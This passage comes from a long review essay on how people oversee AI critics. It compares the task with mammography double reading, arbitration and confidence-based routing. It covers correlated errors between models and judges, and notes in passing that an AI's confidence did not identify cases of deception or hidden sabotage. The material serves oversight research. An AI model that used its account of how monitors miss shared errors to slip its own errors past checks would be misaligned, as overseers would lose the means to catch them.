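Sánchez suggests that this explains an odd pattern in medicine. AI has improved detection in trials where it points to a spot on an image, but it made little difference in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review found. In that trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, and the true difference was probably between −4 and 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have done much better if they had known when to accept its advice. Sánchez suggests they gained little because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, but the trial did not test this.

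The evidence on critiques so far is similar. Contractors choosing between two programs were not significantly more accurate when they had critiques from an early version of OpenAI's critic. Saunders and colleagues' labellers did find more planted flaws with critiques, but they only had to confirm that a summary contradicted the text in front of them, which is closer to looking at a marked spot.

Wrong written advice can make people reason less accurately. Sánchez describes a randomised trice in which 44 doctors could consult a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions on three of those cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unaltered suggestions, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Every doctor had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it reduced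 the harm.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem may therefore be less about trust in machines than about how people use any advice they can't easily check. If so, telling overseers that a critique comes from an AI system probably won't be enough to protect them from its errors.

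Researchers also need to define automation bias carefully. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists a written AI interpretation and a numerical risk. It counted any answer that matched a wrong interpretation as automation bias, but a trainee can reach the same wrong answer independently. If 40% of trainees choose a wrong category with the AI's advice and 25% would have chosen it anyway, the advice accounts for only about 15 of the 40 percentage points.

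None of these trials used false flags, meaning objections to work that is sound. A direct test could take false flags that an AI critic has actually raised, show each one to a random half of the overseers, and have the other half judge the same work without a critic. The difference in overcalls between the two halves would be the effect of the flags.

Measuring the effect of the critic's silence requires a third group. For a faulty program that the critic has flagged correctly, one group would see the flag, one would work without a critic, and one would have the critic but with that flag removed. If the third group misses more bugs than the second, silence is the cause, because both groups review the same bugs and so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. The experimenters should remove only a few flags, about as many as the number of bugs the critic would normally miss, since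 people who keep noticing obvious omissions would soon stop trusting its silence.

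## Combining independent readings and settling disagreement

An overseer who sees a critic's flags while still forming a view can adopt the critic's mistakes. One protection is to have two readers judge the same work separately and compare their verdicts afterwards. European guidelines recommend this for breast screening, where radiologists call it double reading. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) report in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that double reading finds 5% to 17% more cancers than single reading.

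### Three rules for two readers

A programme needs a rule for when the readers disagree. It can act if either reader objects, act only if both do, or send disagreements to a third person, which radiologists call arbitration.

Suppose two overseers each catch 70% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of sound answers, and their mistakes are independent. The "either" rule misses an error only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Here are the results for 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty, if the third person is as good as the other two.

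| Rule | Sensitivity | Overcall rate | Errors caught | Overcalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 |
| Act if either objects | 91% | 19% | 46 | 181 |
| Act only if both object | 49% | 1% | 25 | 10 |
| Third person settles disagreements | 78% | 3% | 39 | 27 |

The "either" and "both" rules trade misses against overcalls, much as moving a threshold does. Arbitration produces fewer misses and fewer overcalls than a single overseer, but it requires a second reading of every answer and a third reading of the 192 disputed answers.

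The improvement depends entirely on the third person's judgment. If a coin toss settled the disputes, sensitivity would be 49% plus half of 42%, or 70%, and the overcall rate would be 10%, the same as one overseer achieves alone. Disputed answers are probably harder than average, so the third person will do worse on them than the table assumes.

### When both readers make the same mistakes

Readers' mistakes are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the readers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

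share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two readers are equally good, adding the second therefore raises sensitivity under the "either" rule by (1 − ρ) × *m*(1 − *m*). In the example, the gain is 21 percentage points if the misses are independent, about 15 if their correlation is 0.3, and zero if both readers miss the same errors.

The same arithmetic applies to a critic and the model it checks. Suppose the model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the critic would get 10% of the same questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of the questions, and the critic catches 90% of the model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between different models' text answers, both are wrong on 2.1% of the questions, and the critic catches only 57% of the errors; it would catch none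 if it shared all the model's mistakes.

A critic built on the same model as the writer is presumably closer to that last case, but it won't necessarily share all of the writer's mistakes, because checking is a different task from writing and a critic that runs the code has evidence the writer may have lacked.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using probes that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by family.

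In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. This agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Better critics may therefore catch more errors overall, but an error that one of them misses may be more likely to be missed by the others too.

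Adding more critics quickly stops helping. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, at 3.5.

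Some shared mistakes are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they share a mistake. Someone could ask two critics whether a function can open files outside /safedir, and separately whether it can open only files inside. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the mistakes that models shared in their text answers.

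A reviewer's skill can matter more than its independence. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had two models write programs and review both their own drafts and each other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

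Claude was the stronger writer, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse overall. GPT-5.5's drafts improved nearly as much when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself as when Claude did.

A different model also raises false flags of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributes 9% of the false flags in cross-model review to the reviewer relying on its training data instead of the work in front of it. In most of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. The 9% is a rough estimate because the classification used keywords that nobody validated.

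### One reader with CAD instead of two readers

Double reading is expensive, and many countries have too few radiologists. In the American studies described earlier, adding CAD to a single reader's work did not clearly improve accuracy. A British trial, CADET II, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers.

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD), or both. Among the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. The call-back rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a difference of about 140 women.

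The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers but disagreed on many of them. Azavedo and colleagues report that both methods found the same 170 cancers, so only double reading found another 29 and only single reading with CAD found another 28. The published sensitivities of about 87% are calculated from the total of 227, which leaves out every cancer that both methods missed.

If the two methods had missed cancers independently, only about five would have been missed by both. The true number was probably far higher. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in its double-reading group. At that rate, there would be about 50 among the 28,204 British women, and counting them as misses would lower both methods' sensitivity to about 72%. Many interval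 cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier images, so additional readers can't find them.

Azavedo and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence on whether single reading with CAD is as accurate as double reading. They screened 1,049 abstracts and found four studies that met their criteria. Only CADET II was better than low quality, and the other three gave conflicting results, so they concluded that the evidence was insufficient. CADET II used scanned film, its readers all had at least six years' experience, and follow-up was incomplete. Its 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from about −7 to +7 percentage points, which suggests that a large difference is unlikely but doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent.

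### Saving the second reader for suspicious cases

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on 80,033 women. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with cut-offs meant to put about a tenth at each score. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images unmarked, then with suspicious spots marked.

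| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

A second reading of the lowest-scored examinations could hardly have found many more cancers, because the first found only one per 5,000 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 for standard double reading. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. These 490 examinations contained more than half of the cancers found in the AI group.

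Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected low scores to make them less likely to call back healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. The second reader also saw the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region. MASAI therefore did not test independent readings, and its results can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of one reader or two.

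The final results cover 105,934 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with 98.5% specificity in both. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so this result does not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as one. The interval does rule out a 20% increase, the trial's limit for calling the AI procedure no worse.

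Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the higher detection rate, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Still, a procedure with far fewer readings found more cancers without more false alarms. This is better evidence than CADET II provided, though it comes from one centre and one AI system, with mostly experienced radiologists.

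### What panels do with a machine's objection

AI can also replace the second reader, giving its own verdict on every mammogram. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024) used Australian records to simulate screening, and found that using AI as a second reader, or to filter out cases it was very confident about, raised sensitivity by about 2%. But simulated results like these rely on assumptions about what people will do when they disagree with the AI.

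In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people settle those disagreements. The study used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and replaced the original second reader with a Google system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated after seeing the first reader's opinion, any earlier mammograms, and boxes around the spots the AI found suspicious, but no scores.

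After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was about the same. Both sensitivities are low because the count includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI had flagged many of the cancers diagnosed later, but the panels rejected most of those flags. The numbers of flagged cancers below are estimates from the published percentages.

| Women the AI flagged | Flags | Overruled | Share overruled |
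|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | about 68 | 52 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The panels kept nearly all the flags on cancers that people had originally found, partly because one centre sent a case to arbitration only if the readers disagreed. When the AI flagged a cancer that people had originally missed, the panels overruled it about as often as when it flagged a healthy woman. On these figures, arbitration removed most of the benefit expected from an independent second reader.

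Some of those rejections were reasonable. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases with a known cancer location, the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. Since the AI flagged 7% of healthy women, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 later cancers by coincidence. But in 44 cases it had marked the cancer in at least one view, and in 20 of those it had also marked other spots, which may have distracted the panel.

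Another cause was that the readers could see earlier mammograms, which they knew the AI could not use. Three-quarters of the overruled cases had these images, compared with about half of all arbitrated AI cases. A spot that has not changed in three years looks harmless, so a panel could have had good reason to dismiss a flag that later proved right.

Other studies also find that panels dismiss AI flags more often than human ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and a panel discussed those that any of them flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, panels called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women called back, 22% of those flagged by AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist.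 Per 1,000 flags, that is about 10 cancers from 46 call-backs for AI and 5 from 142 for a single radiologist.

The panels were probably too sceptical of the AI, or too trusting of their colleagues. The 22% doesn't prove this, though, because the panels may have accepted only the most obvious AI flags. The researchers still had to follow up the women whom the panels cleared.

Panels can dismiss false flags quickly. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), AI served as an extra reader and sent 1,345 more cases to arbitration. Senior readers called back 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine reading. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases to arbitration and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

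The total time saved also depends on which cases go to arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, AI cut the number of ordinary readings by about half at both centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed call-back. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the first centre would save 36% of reading time and the second 44%.

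The arbitration rule affects the first readers too. At the centre where a panel checked every call-back, at least one of the two human readers flagged 11% of healthy women, compared with 6% at the other centre. After arbitration, both centres called back about 3.5% of healthy women. People seem to object more freely when they know someone will check, so a developer who changes the arbitration rule should measure the overseers' error rates again.

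### Judging critiques of critiques

When a critic and an overseer disagree about an essay or a proof, a third person may not be able to judge the work directly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

An experiment tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict, and others read two of these critiques and gave a final verdict. Because the final verdict uses the work of five people, a fair comparison is with a vote that takes about the same effort.

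| Questions | One person's answer | Verdict after reading two critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil-service test | 70% | 86% | 85% |

The final verdicts were much better than single answers, but they beat a vote by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the improvement over single answers could therefore have come from pooling several people's work.

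In another test, AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and the questions were harder ones that the models answered better than the participants did. People got 44% of the mathematics questions right unaided. With material from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, they got 69% right after reading two answers, 70% after two critiques, and 66% after critiques of those critiques. This last step lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. In three of the four, people who read two critiques did better than the model given the same task, so their own judgment contributed to the result.

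These questions exclude the hardest kind of shared error, because Wen, Lou and colleagues removed every question that the model always got wrong. On those questions, all its critiques would be likely to repeat the mistake. In a separate test with models as judges, third-level critiques from two smaller models reached the right answer less than 3% of the time when both original answers were wrong.

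### What AI critics can borrow from screening

The order of work is the easiest part of screening practice to copy. An overseer can record a verdict before seeing the critic's, and a third person can settle disagreements. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, recommend that screening readers work without seeing each other's verdicts because this best shows how well each reader performs. Separate verdicts would likewise show an organisation how often its critic and its overseers miss the same planted errors.

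If its critic ranks errors well on a given kind of work, an organisation can also reserve second readings for the work the critic scores as most suspicious, as MASAI did. Arbiters need better evidence than boxes on an image. A critic can give them an input that makes the program fail or the passage that contradicts a claim. If the arbiter will rely on the critic, the critic should see the project's history.

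Other parts of the screening record depend on learning later who had cancer. MASAI's designers could choose a cut-off at 10 because earlier studies had shown how many cancers fell at each score, and interval cancers then showed whether single reading had been safe. Warren and colleagues needed their 39 months of follow-up to count the 80 later cancers that panels had dismissed, because those flags looked like false alarms at the time of arbitration.

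Bug reports and failures can eventually show that an arbiter was wrong to dismiss some objections to code. There may be no such evidence for an essay or a research plan, which leaves the arbiter's verdict as the only record. If developers then train the critic on those verdicts, they will teach it to stop raising correct objections that arbiters can't recognise.

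## Sending cases to people and choosing what they see

Double reading with arbitration takes a lot of staff time. Confidence-based routing can save much of it by letting an AI system decide the items where its confidence is high and giving people the rest. The MASAI trial used AI risk scores more cautiously, to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two, so a person still looked at every one.

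### Routing at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 per sentence on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. With only two possible verdicts, the confidence was always at least 50%.

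The team also had 475 online workers rate the sentences without help. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, but accuracy rose to 89.3% when the workers' votes replaced its verdicts on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | People's vote right |
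|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |

The last row follows from the other two. (The study's appendix puts the overall vote at 84.7%, which would give people 87% in the last row, still behind the AI.) The gain from routing is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

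Here that is 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points.

Routing improved accuracy only because the AI's confidence scores identified sentences it was likely to get wrong and because people made different mistakes from the AI. If the scores had been random, the 280 sentences would have resembled all the others, and giving them to people would have lowered accuracy by about one point. If the sentences that confused the AI had confused people equally, both would have scored about 60% on them, and routing would not have improved accuracy.

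Routing depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well the confidence scores separate correct judgments from incorrect ones, although Jain and colleagues credit the AI's good calibration. If every score had been 10 points too high, raising the threshold to 72% would have selected the same 280 sentences. Calibration matters more when a developer has to set the threshold without checked cases to test it on.

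The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result, so the true gain may be a little smaller. Routing also takes a lot of work. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, people spent roughly 60 hours to correct a net 30 verdicts, or about two hours each.

### Where routing gained almost nothing

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions, including long documents, graduate-level science and conversations that might involve deception. This time the researchers set the thresholds on questions separate from the test questions. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and a majority vote of online workers answered 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone from chance.

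The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. Routing by the AI's confidence gained about a twentieth of that. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%, so sending people all of those questions would have lowered overall accuracy by about a point.

The deception questions had the opposite problem. In two of the three sets, people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. For example, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. But the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify which cases needed a person.

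That is a serious limit for anyone who wants people to catch deceptive AI systems. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for other signals, such as probes that detect when a model is confidently wrong. Experts might have added more than the study's non-expert participants did, especially on the science questions.

### Ten ways to present a doubtful case

Someone has to decide how much of the AI's work to show the people who review the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 online workers. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which paired an AI argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it was not.

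Only the evidence group did significantly better than the people working alone. The table compares its results with those for a fuller display on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

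The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Showing people the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Showing reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to accept the AI's mistakes, as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

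Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score, but without reasoning, also caused significant over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone caused no significant over-reliance, though people were slightly less accurate on the AI's mistakes than they were without help. The debate caused no over-reliance, but it led to the lowest accuracy of all, at 64.9%. Many people may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

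People relied on the assistant too much even though they saw an on-screen warning that it could be misleading, and its stated confidence on these sentences was never above about 62%. They still followed its wrong verdicts when the team offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right.

All these results come from the cases where the AI was least sure. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, the fuller display would be better wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Some fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, but there the AI alone was more accurate than the people it assisted, so there was little reason to ask them.

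Xu and colleagues found similar over-reliance when people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On low-confidence questions, this display raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

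Showing only evidence is harder for an AI critic, because a flag is already a verdict that something is wrong. CriticGPT could present its objection to the /safedir check by showing the path /safedir-old/passwords and the function's result for it, without the word "insecure" or a percentage. To avoid giving the verdict away, the critic would also have to present evidence in the same form for the sound programs it sends to people.

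### Practice changes what helps

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, to test how much it could add to routing. Majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy with routing was 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unassisted people.

Some of that two-point gain may have come from practice rather than evidence. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted votes came from the first round, when the task was new. In a later round, practised people brought routing to 90.3% without any help and 90.5% with evidence. Practice alone could therefore have produced about half of the earlier gain.

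In that later round, the fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. Individuals who saw it were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 74.1% for those working without the AI. People who have become good at a task make fewer mistakes that the AI's conclusions could correct, and a wrong conclusion is more likely to replace a correct judgement.

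Every display also slowed people down, and bare search results slowed them most. An organisation with practised overseers could therefore pay for extra reading time and get no improvement in accuracy.

### Showing flags before or after a first look

The same flag can also be shown to an overseer at different times. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared three ways of showing CAD marks. The participants were students with a short training session, 20 in each of two experiments. They judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 10% of the images contained a cancer that Kunar had copied in from another mammogram. The simulated software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20% and left 20% unmarked. It also put a false mark on a quarter of the healthy images.

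In the first experiment, the marks appeared either automatically with the image or only if the student asked for them after giving a first answer.

| Display | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 26% | 30% |
| On request | 32% | 17% |

Students asked for the marks in only 34% of trials, so they saw fewer correct marks and fewer false ones, which explains both differences. Their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, measured by d′, was the same with both displays.

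Which display is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If these rates applied to 1,000 items with 100 errors, automatic display would prevent 6 misses and cause 117 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With 50 errors among the 1,000 items, a miss would have to be more than about 40 times as bad.

In the second experiment, students always saw the marks after their first answer and could then change it. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when marks appeared automatically. False alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit came from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. When the mark was correct, students missed slightly more cancers when they answered first (11%) than when marks appeared automatically (6%), possibly because they stuck to their first answer.

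Looking for cancers before seeing the software's marks did not help significantly with those the software left unmarked. Asking overseers for a verdict before they see a critic's flags may therefore protect them from a misplaced flag without solving the problem of errors the critic doesn't flag.

These students gave their first answer in little more than a second, and the study used only four different cancers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about radiologists or programmers. The low demand for optional marks may generalize better. An earlier study that Kunar cites found that other mammogram readers also made limited use of marks they had to ask for.

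### "Present", "likely" and "absent"

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. In four experiments with 152 non-experts, each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software was correct about two-thirds of the time for both cancers and healthy images. The experiments differed only in the wording of the messages and in whether every image had one.

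| Message when the software suspected cancer | Message otherwise | Call-back rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | 16.7% | 67.6% |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | 16.5% | 61.0% |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 15.5% | 64.6% |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The differences in call-back rate (here, the share of images that people judged to contain a cancer), precision and false alarms could all be due to chance, but people missed the fewest cancers with the first version, which showed a definite message only when the software suspected cancer. They missed more when every image had a message. A notice that a critic has found no problems, like the one Anthropic's code reviewer posts, could also lead people to miss more, because it gives explicit approval where there would otherwise be no message.

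The definite wording increased over-reliance, meaning that misses depended more on whether the software had flagged the cancer, but the vaguer wording did not reduce misses overall. The software was equally accurate whether it said "present" or "likely", so "likely" gave people no information about which flags to trust. A critic that used "likely" for flags with a 60% chance of being right and "certain" for flags with a 95% chance would give them that information. The study did not test such a critic, so it doesn't show that honest expressions of doubt are useless.

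### Whether to display the confidence score

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that confidence scores are among the most valuable signals for deciding when to accept an AI system's advice, if they are higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. An experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports showing these scores, at least when people have to decide every case.

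Researchers had 1,501 people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared beside GPT-4o's calibrated probability that it was true. The researchers used people's accuracy at each probability to predict how other arrangements would perform.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 67.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 73.2% |
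| People | The exact probability | 73.5% |
| AI | | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No probability for the individual case | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The exact probability | 75.1% |

This first experiment measured the exact-probability figure for people deciding everything. The AI's own accuracy was also measured, and the other figures are predictions. A second experiment tested five of these arrangements on new participants, and all the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions.

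Showing people the AI's probability raised accuracy by about six points when they decided every case, and three levels worked almost as well as exact numbers. When the AI decided every statement it rated below 33% or above 69%, showing the probability added only 0.3 points, as exact numbers made little difference within the remaining range. This may also be why showing confidence helped so little in Jain and colleagues' displays, where routing had left only a narrow range of low scores.

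The six points are not purely the effect of confidence, because a 90% probability that a statement is true also gives the AI's verdict. People who saw the probabilities were barely more accurate than the AI alone. They gave too little weight to the AI when it was confident, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure, so a confident error would get less scrutiny.

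People add less accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

Experts can also misuse a displayed probability. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 227 radiologists an AI system's probabilities for diseases visible on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

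The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but that alone would not have made them worse. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement looks like confirmation even though they have made the same mistake. The best arrangement gave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. By contrast, showing radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, improved their accuracy.

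Even a well-calibrated probability may not influence people's decisions as intended. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people rain forecasts and predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. People's decisions followed the probabilities more closely only when the researchers both calibrated them and corrected for the way people perceive probabilities. Under the researchers' formula, people perceive a displayed 90% as about 79%, so a forecaster who wants to convey 79% should display roughly 90%. People did not report trusting the corrected forecasts more.

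This correction is risky for a critic. An overseer who kept a record of flags labelled 90% would find that only 79% were right. Following the critic more closely is also undesirable if the critic makes errors the overseer could have noticed.

Other experiments suggest that people notice displayed confidence but don't always act on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

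Explanations don't reliably fix the opposite problem, trusting the AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy, but only to 49.8%. When explanations were added, accuracy was 48.8%, although people felt more confident.

The evidence is therefore stronger for using a critic's confidence to route and rank cases than for showing it to people who judge only the doubtful ones. Showing it makes more sense when the law or the organisation requires a person to decide every case. Three levels of confidence are probably enough, and they avoid implying more precision than most critics have.

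### Matching the choice to the overseer and the costs

The break-even rule for raising flags also applies to routing, with an allowance for bugs that the person misses. If a program that would otherwise go ahead has a chance *p* of containing a bug, and the person catches a share *h* of such bugs, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × cost of the bug > cost of the check,

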